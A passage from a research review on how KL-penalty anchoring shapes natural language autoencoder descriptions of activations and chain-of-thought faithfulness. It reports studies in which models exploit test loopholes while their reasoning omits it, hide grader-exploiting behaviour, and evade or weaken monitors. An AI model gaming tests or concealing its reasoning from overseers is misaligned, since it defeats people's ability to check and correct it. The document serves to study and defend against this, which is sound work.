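The models in most of these experiments were tiny by current standards. Lee and colleagues' translators had a single layer of 256 units, and the language models were small too. A modern reference model given the whole prompt would probably assign a very low probability to "punk" in a caption about a toddler. The drift in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to how much drift a KL penalty would allow today.

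Results from newer models are mixed. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) took pretrained models that handle both images and text and trained them to communicate successfully in few words over repeated games. The models developed shorthand that people could still follow, and people responded faster. So training on a task can change a model's language without making it unintelligible to people.

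Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, found that the reasoning of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters could become less readable when they were trained on school mathematics. They measured this by having other models guess the final answer from parts of the reasoning, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning on correct answers than after fine-tuning on worked examples, even at similar accuracy. Separately trained copies of the same model also had more trouble following each other's reasoning, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction. Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no such loss. They used only one dataset and didn't test whether a penalty would prevent the drift.

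The tasks also differ from oversight in what they reward. The receiver sees only the message, so the sender is rewarded for including the information the receiver needs in some form. A reasoning model, by contrast, can often reach its answer without writing down what an overseer wants to know. The theory predicts that anchoring is riskiest in that situation, and none of these games reproduces it.

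## Text descriptions of a model's internal activations

Natural language autoencoders apply the sender-and-receiver design to a model's own activations. An activation can hold information that the model never writes down, but it consists of thousands of numbers that nobody can read directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The reward depends only on how well a second model can rebuild the activation from the text, and separate anchoring keeps the text readable. The results are therefore directly relevant to how anchoring affects text about an internal state.

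### From an activation to text and back

The system consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description, usually four or five short passages. The reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Each step of the main training works like this:

1. The researchers run the model under study on some text and record its activation at one token, typically at a layer about two thirds of the way through.
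2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token's usual vector, and writes several descriptions.
3. The reconstructor predicts the activation from each description alone.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that led to small errors, and ordinary regression reduces the reconstructor's errors.

For an activation $h$ and a reconstruction $\hat h$, the error is the squared distance between them. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the average error with the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar h$:

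$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.60 and the reconstructor's average error is 0.18, the FVE is 0.70. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1.

A KL penalty and a warm start before the main training keep the descriptions readable. For the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off at a random point and described the features a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these descriptions from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from them. The researchers added the warm start because early runs collapsed into garbled text. With it, the descriptions kept the style of Claude's short paragraphs throughout training.

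Claude had the passage but not the activation, so its descriptions were guesses about what another model might be computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that this introduces unknown biases.

Like the XSum news summaries, the warm start can train a model to include details that its input lacks. The verbalizer learns to imitate a writer who has the whole passage, including its names and quotations, but its only input is a single activation. If the activation doesn't contain a name, the verbalizer can best imitate the writer by guessing a likely one.

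### Which reference model the penalty uses

The KL penalty compares the verbalizer's current next-word probabilities with those it had after the warm start, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026). Two later implementations are consistent with this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a KL coefficient of 0.01 "against the run's starting checkpoint"; Mossing also worked on the original method. *Gemma-4-26B-A4B NLA*, by a developer known as ceselder, reports the same coefficient, with a frozen copy of the warm-started verbalizer as the reference.

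This reference model takes the activation as input. Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, but there the reference is the original Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. It receives only the words of the description so far, without the activation or the instructions, so the penalty is unconditional.

The difference can be large for a single word. In a hypothetical example, an activation indicates that the user is Russian. The original model, without the activation, might write "Russian" at that point one time in 5,000, while the warm-started verbalizer might write it one time in three. A verbalizer that always writes the word would then have a divergence of 8.5 nats from the original model and 1.1 nats from the warm-started verbalizer.

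The two penalties could be equally large for a statement that Claude's summaries would almost never contain. Both therefore favour descriptions of the passage over descriptions of unusual reasoning, unless the unusual statement helps the reconstructor enough to outweigh the penalty. An overseer may care most about these unusual statements, such as one about a model trying to mislead whoever grades its work.

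There is no simple way to calculate that break-even point, because the released training code and Chalnev's code both use GRPO. This form of reinforcement learning scores each description relative to others of the same activation and rescales the differences, so a coefficient of 0.01 here is not comparable with the β of 0.02 in the earlier examples.

Even with Chalnev's penalty, the descriptions carried a good deal of information. When Chalnev generated descriptions for 1,000 activations and rebuilt an activation from each, the rebuilt activation was closest to its own original 95.7% of the time, which requires more than 9 bits of information per description. But the descriptions were often wrong. For a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, one described Sarah giving away marbles.

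### Better reconstruction without better accuracy

Reinforcement learning raised the FVE of the Anthropic systems from about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start to between 0.6 and 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five tests in which they could predict what an activation should contain, and scores rose on all of them, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, Opus 4.6's score rose from 83% to 86%.

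Over the same training, the descriptions became more informative, but their writing quality declined steadily and the rate of false claims about the passage stayed roughly flat.

Part of the decline in writing quality seems to have been unnecessary for good reconstruction. The researchers had applied a logarithm to the reward to limit the influence of a few very large errors in an earlier setup. When they removed it in informal experiments, training was slower and one group of test scores fell slightly, but writing quality and coherence were much higher at the same FVE.

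The verbalizer and the reconstructor could have developed a private code hidden in the readable text. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote descriptions and measured how much the reconstructor's FVE fell. It fell little when they paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French or shuffled the order of the passages, so the information seems to be mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words. It fell much more when they condensed each description to a few sentences or rewrote it to be coherent.

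They say FVE fell because these last two changes remove content. The coherence rewrite deleted claims that contradicted each other, so one would expect FVE to fall even without a private code.

This also suggests that contradictory claims can be useful to the reconstructor. For example, an activation might indicate a date around 1520 without fixing the year. A verbalizer could write "1519" in one sentence and "1521" in another, and the reconstructor could learn to treat the pair as an approximate date. Editing the text to give a single year would make it more coherent but might make it less informative. Writing "around 1520" would avoid the problem, but the reward doesn't distinguish between that phrase and the contradictory pair.

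### How accurate the claims are

Specific claims are much less accurate than general ones. For the Opus 4.6 system, the passage supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about finer details such as quotations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even the false claims were usually related to the passage. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a real chronicle that did not appear in the text.

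They also deleted claims one at a time to see how much the reconstruction depended on each. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were noisy, so reconstruction is a weak test of whether an individual claim is true. Claims that reappeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

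All these rates measure faithfulness to the passage. Nobody has a record of what an activation represents, so nobody can compute the same rates for claims about the model's internal state. The rates are still a warning, because readers have no obvious reason to trust those claims more than the claims about the passage.

A further experiment shows why false details survive. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* describes a system trained on Qwen3.6-27B and reports that the input didn't support about 90% of the system's specific claims. Across 400 descriptions, replacing names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219 on average. Rewriting the topics and style while keeping those specifics lowered it by only 0.072.

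A wrong name can still help the reconstructor. If the verbalizer tends to write "Redmond" for activations connected with Microsoft, the reconstructor can learn that association even when the passage doesn't mention Redmond. But a person reading the description would wrongly believe that the passage mentions Redmond.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because replacing a name both removes information and points the reconstructor towards a different activation. Some of the replaced quotations may also have been the passage's last few words, which descriptions usually get right.

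### Starting from false descriptions

If the reward mostly shapes how informative the text is, the text's accuracy may depend on the warm start. Researchers tested this in 2026 by changing what Claude wrote for the warm start. They used Anthropic's released code and the model Qwen2.5-7B, but only a fifth of the original number of documents. With ordinary descriptions, their system reached an FVE of 0.70. In *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, kitft gives 0.752 for the released version, measured on the kind of text used in its training.

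In the mildest version, the researchers added a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed to every description. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably wrote the sentence. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 iterations, about 12% of the run.

They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, so that it would be harder to separate from the useful content. The share of descriptions that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% after 100 iterations and 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 descriptions in 1,000 still mentioned Carthage, and neither expressed affection for it.

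In the most revealing version, the researchers told Claude to make every statement false. Claude didn't fully succeed, and it almost always quoted the last words of the passage correctly. To measure accuracy, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 split descriptions of 1,000 new passages into claims and score each claim against its passage, with partial credit.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
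|---|---|---|
| FVE from Claude's own descriptions, before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Accurate claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Accurate claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The system that started from falsehoods almost completely caught up with the ordinary one in reconstruction, but its claims remained about a tenth as accurate. A high FVE is therefore not evidence that a description is true. Even in the ordinary system, the share of accurate claims fell by almost two thirds.

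The Carthage results and the false descriptions fit the theory well. The Carthage sentence took up space in a description limited to 150 tokens and gave the reconstructor no information, so dropping it improved the reward. The penalty was far too weak to preserve it. If the reconstructor could already use a false claim, replacing it with a true one brought little or no extra reward, so there was hardly any pressure to change it.

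The ordinary system's claims were most accurate just after the warm start, when it was closest to the reference model, and became less accurate as it moved away, so its inaccuracy shouldn't be attributed to anchoring. A stronger penalty might have kept its accuracy nearer to 21%, and would presumably have kept the false version's accuracy nearer to zero. The researchers didn't vary the strength of the penalty, so these are only predictions, but they match Roit and colleagues' result with summarizers, where the effect of staying close to the reference model also depended on how accurate that model was.

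### Why false text can work so well

The researchers offered two explanations for the high FVE. One is that a few true words account for most of it. Earlier tests had found that removing a description's final paragraph, which is about the last token of the passage, ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two paragraphs barely affected it. A system they trained on final paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67 in a shorter run. Since Claude had quoted the last words correctly even when told to lie, the false descriptions may have contained nearly everything needed for the reconstruction.

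The other explanation is that the falsehoods form a pattern. Claude was asked to write falsely about a workshop on Latin American textiles, and it placed the craft's origin in Portuguese fishing villages. This false claim still shows that the passage is about a traditional craft. A reconstructor trained on enough such examples could learn which falsehoods go with which topics.

The test with final paragraphs favours the first explanation, because the rest of the text could add very little. The name-swapping experiment is some evidence for the second. Both could be true. If the first is right, much of a description is filler around a correct quotation that the reader could have found in the passage. If the second is right, the text informs only readers who have learned how its errors relate to the truth.

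These results come from one small and fairly old model with limited training data, and a drop from 21% to 7.6% may not be typical of larger models. The Opus 4.6 system was far more accurate despite a lower FVE of 0.61, and its rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training instead of rising. The two groups used different judges and different ways of sorting claims, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

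### How much of the text is needed

Another experimenter, using Qwen3-8B, tested for filler by subtracting a small amount of reward for every token the verbalizer wrote. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, descriptions became 28% shorter, while FVE rose by 0.007. With a penalty of 0.002, they became about 40% shorter, and FVE fell by only 0.015.

The experimenter suggests that much of a normal description may be there only to keep the KL penalty low. This is plausible because the warm-started verbalizer rarely stops early. Stopping after two sentences is unlikely under the reference model, so the penalty discourages it even when the remaining sentences add nothing.

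Some of the saving came from terser wording, but the experimenter didn't measure how much, or whether shorter descriptions contained fewer false claims. The reconstructor accidentally stayed fixed during training, although repeating two of the runs with this corrected gave similar results.

Under a much heavier penalty of 0.03 per token, the verbalizer usually wrote only a few words repeating the end of the passage, and occasionally nothing. A reader who has the passage learns nothing from those words, but they help the reconstructor more than any other text of that length. Information about whether a model suspects it is being tested may account for only a tiny part of the activation, so a reward for reconstruction gives it little weight.

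### Paying for accuracy

The theory predicts that even a modest reward for stating the truth should make text more accurate. Two experiments tried it.

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* added a bonus to the training reward equal to the share of names and numbers in a description that appear in the original text. Over 800 more training steps, that share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419, so the wrong names were not needed for good reconstruction in this system. Part of the gain comes from training on the same score used to measure it, and that score counts only exact matches. But language-model judges also preferred the descriptions from the new training 83.6% of the time.

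Bazzani and Mossing used a language model to check claims against the passage and several possible continuations. The resulting score accounted for about half the variation in reward. When they applied this check throughout training, false claims became rarer, but mainly because the descriptions became vague. For a passage about a Korean language programme's event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary system wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with fact-checking described an academic event involving Korean language or culture in a "likely university setting".

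As with summaries, a system can seem more faithful by saying less. Bazzani and Mossing reduced this problem by adding the fact-checking reward only for the last 50 iterations, after 500 without it. Claim accuracy then improved substantially, while a judge's rating of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The system mainly got worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activation.

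### What a monitor can learn from a fluent description

An overseer needs to tell a true account of a model from a false one that sounds just as plausible. Denamganaï tested this with the released systems for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. For each of about 95 real conversations per model, a generator wrote a true account, then made false versions by changing one or two of its claims. Monitors ranked the accounts using either the description of an activation or the full transcript.

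The score is the improvement a monitor gets from the right evidence instead of mismatched evidence, as a share of the largest possible improvement. For example, if a monitor gets 40% with mismatched evidence and 55% with the right evidence, it gains 15 of a possible 60 points, so the score is 25%.

Monitors were fairly good at identifying which conversation a description came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. They were much worse at distinguishing true accounts from similar false ones. On this second task, a language model monitor gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the descriptions, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the transcript.

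This is likely because training never requires the verbalizer to rule anything out. A description succeeds if the reconstructor can recover the right activation from it, and "a king of the Joseon dynasty" may work about as well as the name of the wrong king. A private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor doesn't explain it, since for Qwen, a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer did as well as the one that had.

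Denamganaï also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the transcript couldn't settle. The correct label came from rerunning the model without the hint. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could find this information, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint and monitors recovered little from them. Bazzani and Mossing had suggested that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done under other conditions, but in Denamganaï's test they held at least some.

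Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does, much as a nickname can pick out one person in a village without describing them accurately.

Fluent style is not evidence that a description is accurate, because the style comes from the warm start and the penalty. In the Qwen2.5-7B experiment, both systems wrote in much the same style, although one was far less accurate. An overseer can tell from a readable description that the anchoring worked, and can check its claims more easily.

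### Asking questions about an activation

Activation oracles are models that answer a researcher's questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. They are trained on questions with known answers, for instance about a hidden instruction in the prompt that produced the activation. This gives them direct feedback on whether their answers are right, which an autoencoder's reward doesn't provide.

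Oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations, are still unreliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their verbalizers into oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered scores by up to 10 points. The oracles also confidently invented details. When asked why a model had answered as it did about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an unrelated explanation about making a brand name memorable. The researchers found such errors harder to recognise than the verbalizers' errors, because the question suggests what a reasonable answer would look like. Training on a narrow set of questions probably made the oracles more sensitive to wording and more prone to inventing details.

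In Denamganaï's test of close rivals, replacing the description with an oracle's answer gave a 19% gain, so oracles did not solve the problem there either. That oracle received only one general request and no question about the disputed claims.

When a text description fails to extract information from an activation, common answers can take its place. This happened with Chalnev's system, whose warm start used oracle training data. Given an activation from a multiplication problem with a two-digit answer, the system never gave the exact answer in 50 attempts and mostly wrote numbers such as 5, 10, 12 and 15. A linear probe on the same kind of activation found the answer's first digit every time. The experiment doesn't show whether the unconditional penalty, the warm start or the limited training caused the errors.

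### The case from auditing

The descriptions have still helped auditors find things they were missing. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept referring to the user's supposed native language well before the model switched languages. That led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers remained in the original language.

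They also ran a controlled test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the models that grade its answers. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study of those flaws, and further training taught it to hide this behavior. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned of these flaws as a documented phenomenon. Agents with the autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data, and they did better than agents with sparse autoencoders, an older tool that breaks an activation into learned features. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented study, a simple search worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

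A summary of an omelette recipe would almost never mention flaws in grading models, so such a statement is very unlikely under a warm start based on ordinary text. Yet these mentions generally became more common during training, and some descriptions named the Oxford study. Anchoring with the KL penalty didn't prevent an unusual and true statement from appearing. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under study, so it could have produced some of this from its own knowledge instead of reading it from the activation.

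Auditors have also used the method to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described activations at 50 tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 tests, this flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the share of transcripts flagged or left it unchanged.

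Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but not that this state must be a belief about being tested. A state that represents a prompt as sounding artificial would track the same difference. This weaker reading may be enough for an auditor, since either one is a reason to doubt that the model will behave in real use as it did in the test.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a paper from outside Anthropic, applied the method to the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most models trained to conceal one. On a harder test involving models with broadly harmful behaviour, the method beat a baseline that had no access to activations, but it did not beat the best specialised tools.

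Bazzani and Mossing found the descriptions useful for recovering information that Qwen3-8B had but couldn't easily report, such as the native language of an essay's author. Under nearly every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so this advantage may disappear in stronger models.

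They also found that more training didn't always help. Every audit score rose sharply in the first 100 iterations. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to reveal how the model had solved a mathematics problem or when a passage's author had lived. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for rebuilding the activation gradually displaced details useful to an auditor. Stopping early, which is a crude way to stay close to the warm start, would have given the auditor more of these two kinds of information.

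## Reinforcement learning experiments on chains of thought

Programming tasks can create the situation where the theory predicts anchoring does harm, because most of the reward depends on the code, not the reasoning before it.

### The same training with and without a KL penalty

UK AISI's follow-up study tests this most directly, because the runs it compares differed only in the penalty. Golechha, Black and Bloom chose programming problems that the model solved less than 2% of the time. The automatic tests had the same three known loopholes on every problem. The model earned 4 points for passing the tests, whether it solved the problem or used a loophole. Using a loophole was therefore almost the only way to earn those points, although the prompt told the model not to. The reasoning affected the reward only through a separate reward for putting it between the right tags.

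A language model then judged whether the reasoning in each attempt matched the output. An attempt counted as unfaithful if the code used a loophole but the reasoning included no discussion of using it, or if the reasoning included a plan to use a loophole but the code did not use one.

The researchers repeated the comparison with three random seeds on their main model, Olmo-3-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty. Without it, Olmo learned to use the loopholes and said so in its reasoning. They also ran the comparison once on Qwen-2.5-32b, where about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. UK AISI suggests that Qwen's developers had already fine-tuned it on correct reasoning about similar problems. If so, Qwen already tended to describe honest attempts, and removing the penalty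 could not undo that.

### How a small penalty could have such a large effect

The penalty contributed only 2–3% of the total training loss. According to UK AISI, that was enough because the reward for exploiting an easy loophole doesn't depend on whether the reasoning describes it.

UK AISI relates this to a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which divides the reward into one part for the output and one for the reasoning. The two parts conflict when reasoning text that scores well cannot describe the computation that produces a high-scoring output. Developers usually look for such conflicts among the rewards they chose, but a KL penalty also acts as a reward on the reasoning, even if nobody intended it to.

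This still leaves the puzzle from the mathematics, where the formula for the optimum gave the same share of faithful reasoning at any positive penalty strength. The way the penalty enters training may explain the difference. In the earlier invented example with an easy loophole, the reference model announces the loophole one time in a thousand, and the loophole code follows 90% of announcements but only 1% of honest descriptions. Training could then go through two stages:

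1. At first, an announcement makes passing 90 times as likely, so the reward makes announcements more common.
2. Training also makes the loophole code more common after honest descriptions. Once the model writes it there nearly every time, both kinds of reasoning earn the same reward.

The formula penalizes each text for its reasoning and code together. But in training of this type, the penalty is a separate term in the loss that acts on each token's own probability. The penalty for surprising code after an honest description applies only to the code and doesn't discourage the description. The penalty on the reasoning is 6.9 nats for the announcement and almost nothing for the honest description. In the second stage, the announcement would therefore drift back toward a probability of one in a thousand, far below the 8% that the formula gives. Without the penalty, the habit of announcing could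 survive because nothing would discourage it.

UK AISI recommends that developers check their own training records for this sequence, in which a model first reasons its way to a loophole and later drops the reasoning but keeps the behaviour.

### Two attempts to fix the mismatch

When UK AISI applied the penalty only to the code, the mismatch fell by about half, to roughly 50%. Pressure on the reasoning therefore seems to be a large part of the cause, but something else contributes, since otherwise the reasoning should have been as faithful as it is with no penalty.

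One possibility is that the same parameters produce the reasoning and the code, so pulling one toward the reference model also moves the other. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes a similar effect, in which training a model to produce safe-looking outputs can make its reasoning look safe too.

The second fix was to subtract 0.5 points whenever the judge found a mismatch. This made the reasoning almost completely faithful, even though the full KL penalty still applied and a successful loophole still earned 4 points. The theory predicts this, since a modest reward for the truth should outweigh the KL penalty. At a β of 0.02, 0.5 points would offset 25 nats of divergence, but the comparison is rough because the training method rescales rewards. The main weakness is that the same judge applied the 0.5-point penalty and measured faithfulness, so the model may partly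 have learned what satisfies that judge. UK AISI is also unsure whether training on faithfulness has harmful side effects.

### Whether the loopholes needed reasoning

The explanation requires the model to be able to use the loopholes without reasoning in words. An outside researcher tested this on one of the team's released models by deleting all of its reasoning. The model still used a loophole in all 20 samples.

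Other models can do this too. UK AISI gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini several sets of tasks with known flaws and asked for the exploits without any reasoning. The models almost always succeeded, and stronger models have since replaced all three. However, *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports that 11 models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but hardly ever followed hints that required computation.

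UK AISI also considered whether the models had memorised three loopholes that worked everywhere. It rejected this as the cause because the runs without the penalty had the same loopholes and stayed faithful. But memorisation and the penalty could both be necessary, in which case the effect should fade if the loopholes are more varied and harder to find.

### More misalignment in the faithful runs

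Models that openly described the loopholes, whether trained without the penalty or with the penalty for mismatch, had about three times the rate of misaligned behaviour on the team's other tests. UK AISI suggests that a model that reasons explicitly about breaking the rules may learn a more general lesson from being rewarded for it, while a model that stops reasoning about the loophole may just memorise a trick.

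If so, making reasoning easier to monitor could make the model's behaviour worse when the training tasks are flawed. The evidence is thin, though: *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes the misalignment in the team's earlier experiments as inconsistent, even though the models reliably learned to use loopholes. An overseer who can read about a loophole in the model's reasoning also has a chance to fix the task before training continues.

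### How far the result applies

Three seeds of one model and one run of another are enough to show that the effect is real in this setting, but too few to estimate its size elsewhere. The loopholes were few and easy, and the prompt described them. It can also be hard to judge whether a model's reasoning matches its output. UK AISI found that models from another family, GPT-OSS, had learned to write two separate reasoning passages and described the loophole in only one.

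The result also matters only for developers who use a KL penalty, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the developers of GLM-4.5 and of Olmo among those who have omitted it. Omitting the penalty may not make a model much more likely to exploit loopholes. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a model against a flawed judge with KL penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and the model exploited the judge in a similar way at every weight.

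Other training methods could have the same effect as the penalty. In on-policy distillation, for example, a model generates text and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities on it, which also pulls the model's reasoning toward a particular style. UK AISI argues that a company claiming not to train on the chain of thought should disclose any indirect pressure of this kind.

### Rewarding reasoning that other models can follow

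In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) reward a model for writing reasoning that other models can continue. A speaker model answers a question, and the researchers cut its reasoning off at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Three listener models from different developers read the question and each partial chain, then finish the reasoning. The speaker gets one point each time a listener reaches the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer is correct, up to a maximum of nine.

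This also indirectly anchors the speaker's language, because the listeners learned their language elsewhere and stay fixed, so the speaker has to write in a way they already understand. In the loophole case, if the speaker's reasoning described an honest attempt but its code used the loophole, a listener continuing from that reasoning would probably write honest code, and the speaker would lose points for the mismatch.

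This reward alone made reasoning more faithful but answers less accurate. Adding a reward for correct answers left both faithfulness and accuracy slightly worse than in the original model. Sivakumaran and colleagues therefore trained for the two goals separately. In their full method, REMUL, the speaker first trains with the listeners, then learns correct answers by fine-tuning on the answer tokens alone.

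The table averages their results for Qwen3-14B over four sets of reasoning problems. Hint use is how often the model cites a hint as the reason when the hint has changed its answer. Error sensitivity measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the model's accuracy falls when the researchers insert mistakes into its reasoning. A higher value suggests that the answer depends on the written reasoning.

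| Training | Accuracy | Hint use | Error sensitivity | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.70 | 93.2 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.68 | 91.1 |
| Listeners only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.74 | 94.7 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.70 | 93.2 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.73 | 94.1 |
| Hint use only | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.67 | – |

In this experiment, readability and faithfulness rose together. REMUL's reasoning also contained fewer reversals such as "Wait". It was up to 8% shorter on three of the four sets and 2.6% longer on the fourth. The gains in faithfulness were small, but they appeared on several tests that the reward didn't target.

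The last row gives a reason to be cautious about fixes like UK AISI's penalty for mismatch. Rewarding the model for citing hints made it cite them much more often, but its answers became less dependent on its reasoning. UK AISI didn't run a comparable second test, so its model could have the same problem despite the nearly perfect score.

The gain in hint use also depended on variety among the listeners. Most of it disappeared when the listeners were three copies of the speaker. Copies may be able to interpret habits that other models can't, much as an adapting receiver can.

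A listener can still reach the speaker's answer for the wrong reason. If a hint in the question sways both models, their answers will match even if the speaker never mentions the hint.

### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. They want information from the prompt P to reach the answer A through the chain of thought C, and not by a direct route that skips it. They set three conditions:

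- The reasoning is sufficient if it nearly determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty H(A|C) is low.
- It is complete if the prompt tells a reader almost nothing more about the answer once the reader has seen the reasoning, so I(P;A|C) is close to zero.
- It is necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer.

A chain of thought that sounds honest but is followed by code that exploits the loophole fails the second condition, because the prompt's description of the loophole influences the code without appearing in the reasoning.

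Jia and colleagues tested four changes to training. Two block or limit learning through the direct connections from answer tokens to prompt tokens. A third disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt during training. The fourth, CoT Gradient, lets only reasoning-token positions contribute directly to parameter updates, and it was generally the most reliable.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on arithmetic with a hint that was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but rarely mentioned them. All four changes to the training made the hinted number appear in the reasoning much more often. This measure can overstate how often the model acknowledges the hint, since it can write the number without saying where it came from. But when the researchers altered the hint in either the prompt or the reasoning, they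 also found that the answer depended more on the reasoning than after ordinary training.

The second experiment resembles UK AISI's. The model had to repair faulty code, but it could pass the visible tests without fixing the fault. Under every training method, the model learned to do this, passing nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training it almost never revealed the shortcut in its reasoning, while with three of the four changes it did so much more often.

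The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints and added wrong hints afterwards. CoT Gradient matched ordinary training in accuracy, and both models followed the wrong hints about equally often. When the CoT Gradient model followed a hint, the hint appeared in its reasoning about 90% of the time, while the ordinary model's reasoning included the hints it followed less often as training went on. So training can make readable reasoning more faithful without reducing accuracy or moving the reasoning further from ordinary language.

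One of Jia and colleagues' measures also shows that faithfulness is hard to score. They compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Judges found that the first model acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and the second 54.3%. The measure, which was based on how much the answer probabilities changed without the reasoning, wrongly ranked the second model as more faithful.

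### Rewarding information about the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, put a similar idea into the reward. For a prompt x, reasoning z and output o, they estimate how much the reasoning reveals about the output:

$$\hat I=\log \pi(o\mid z,x)-\log\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi(o\mid z_k,x)$$

The first term is the log-probability of the output after its own reasoning. The second is the log of the output's average probability across 16 chains of thought that the model wrote for the same prompt. For example, if an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the score is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A model that writes the loophole code regardless of its reasoning scores about zero.

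Monitoring requires some information of this kind. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the information the reasoning adds, beyond the prompt, about the property being monitored. If I is 0.02 nats, the gain can't exceed 20 percentage points. But information about the output in general isn't sufficient, since it may be unrelated to that property.

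The experiments used three tasks: programming, mathematics, and translating mathematical statements into a formal language. Each task had a flaw that let a bad answer earn full reward. In mathematics and translation, rewarding task success alone sharply reduced a monitor's accuracy, although no reward targeted the reasoning. The models wrote reasoning that looked genuine and then exploited the flaw. Rewarding them for satisfying the monitor made this worse on all three tasks. Adding the information reward kept the monitor much more accurate and made the models exploit the flaws less.

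The same reward can also repair a model afterwards. To do this, Anwar and colleagues penalize divergence from the starting model, but only in the output that follows the reasoning, so the reasoning is free to change. UK AISI's penalty on the code alone also left the reasoning free to change, but about half of the reasoning remained unfaithful. Anwar and colleagues' objective also encourages the model to connect its reasoning to its output.

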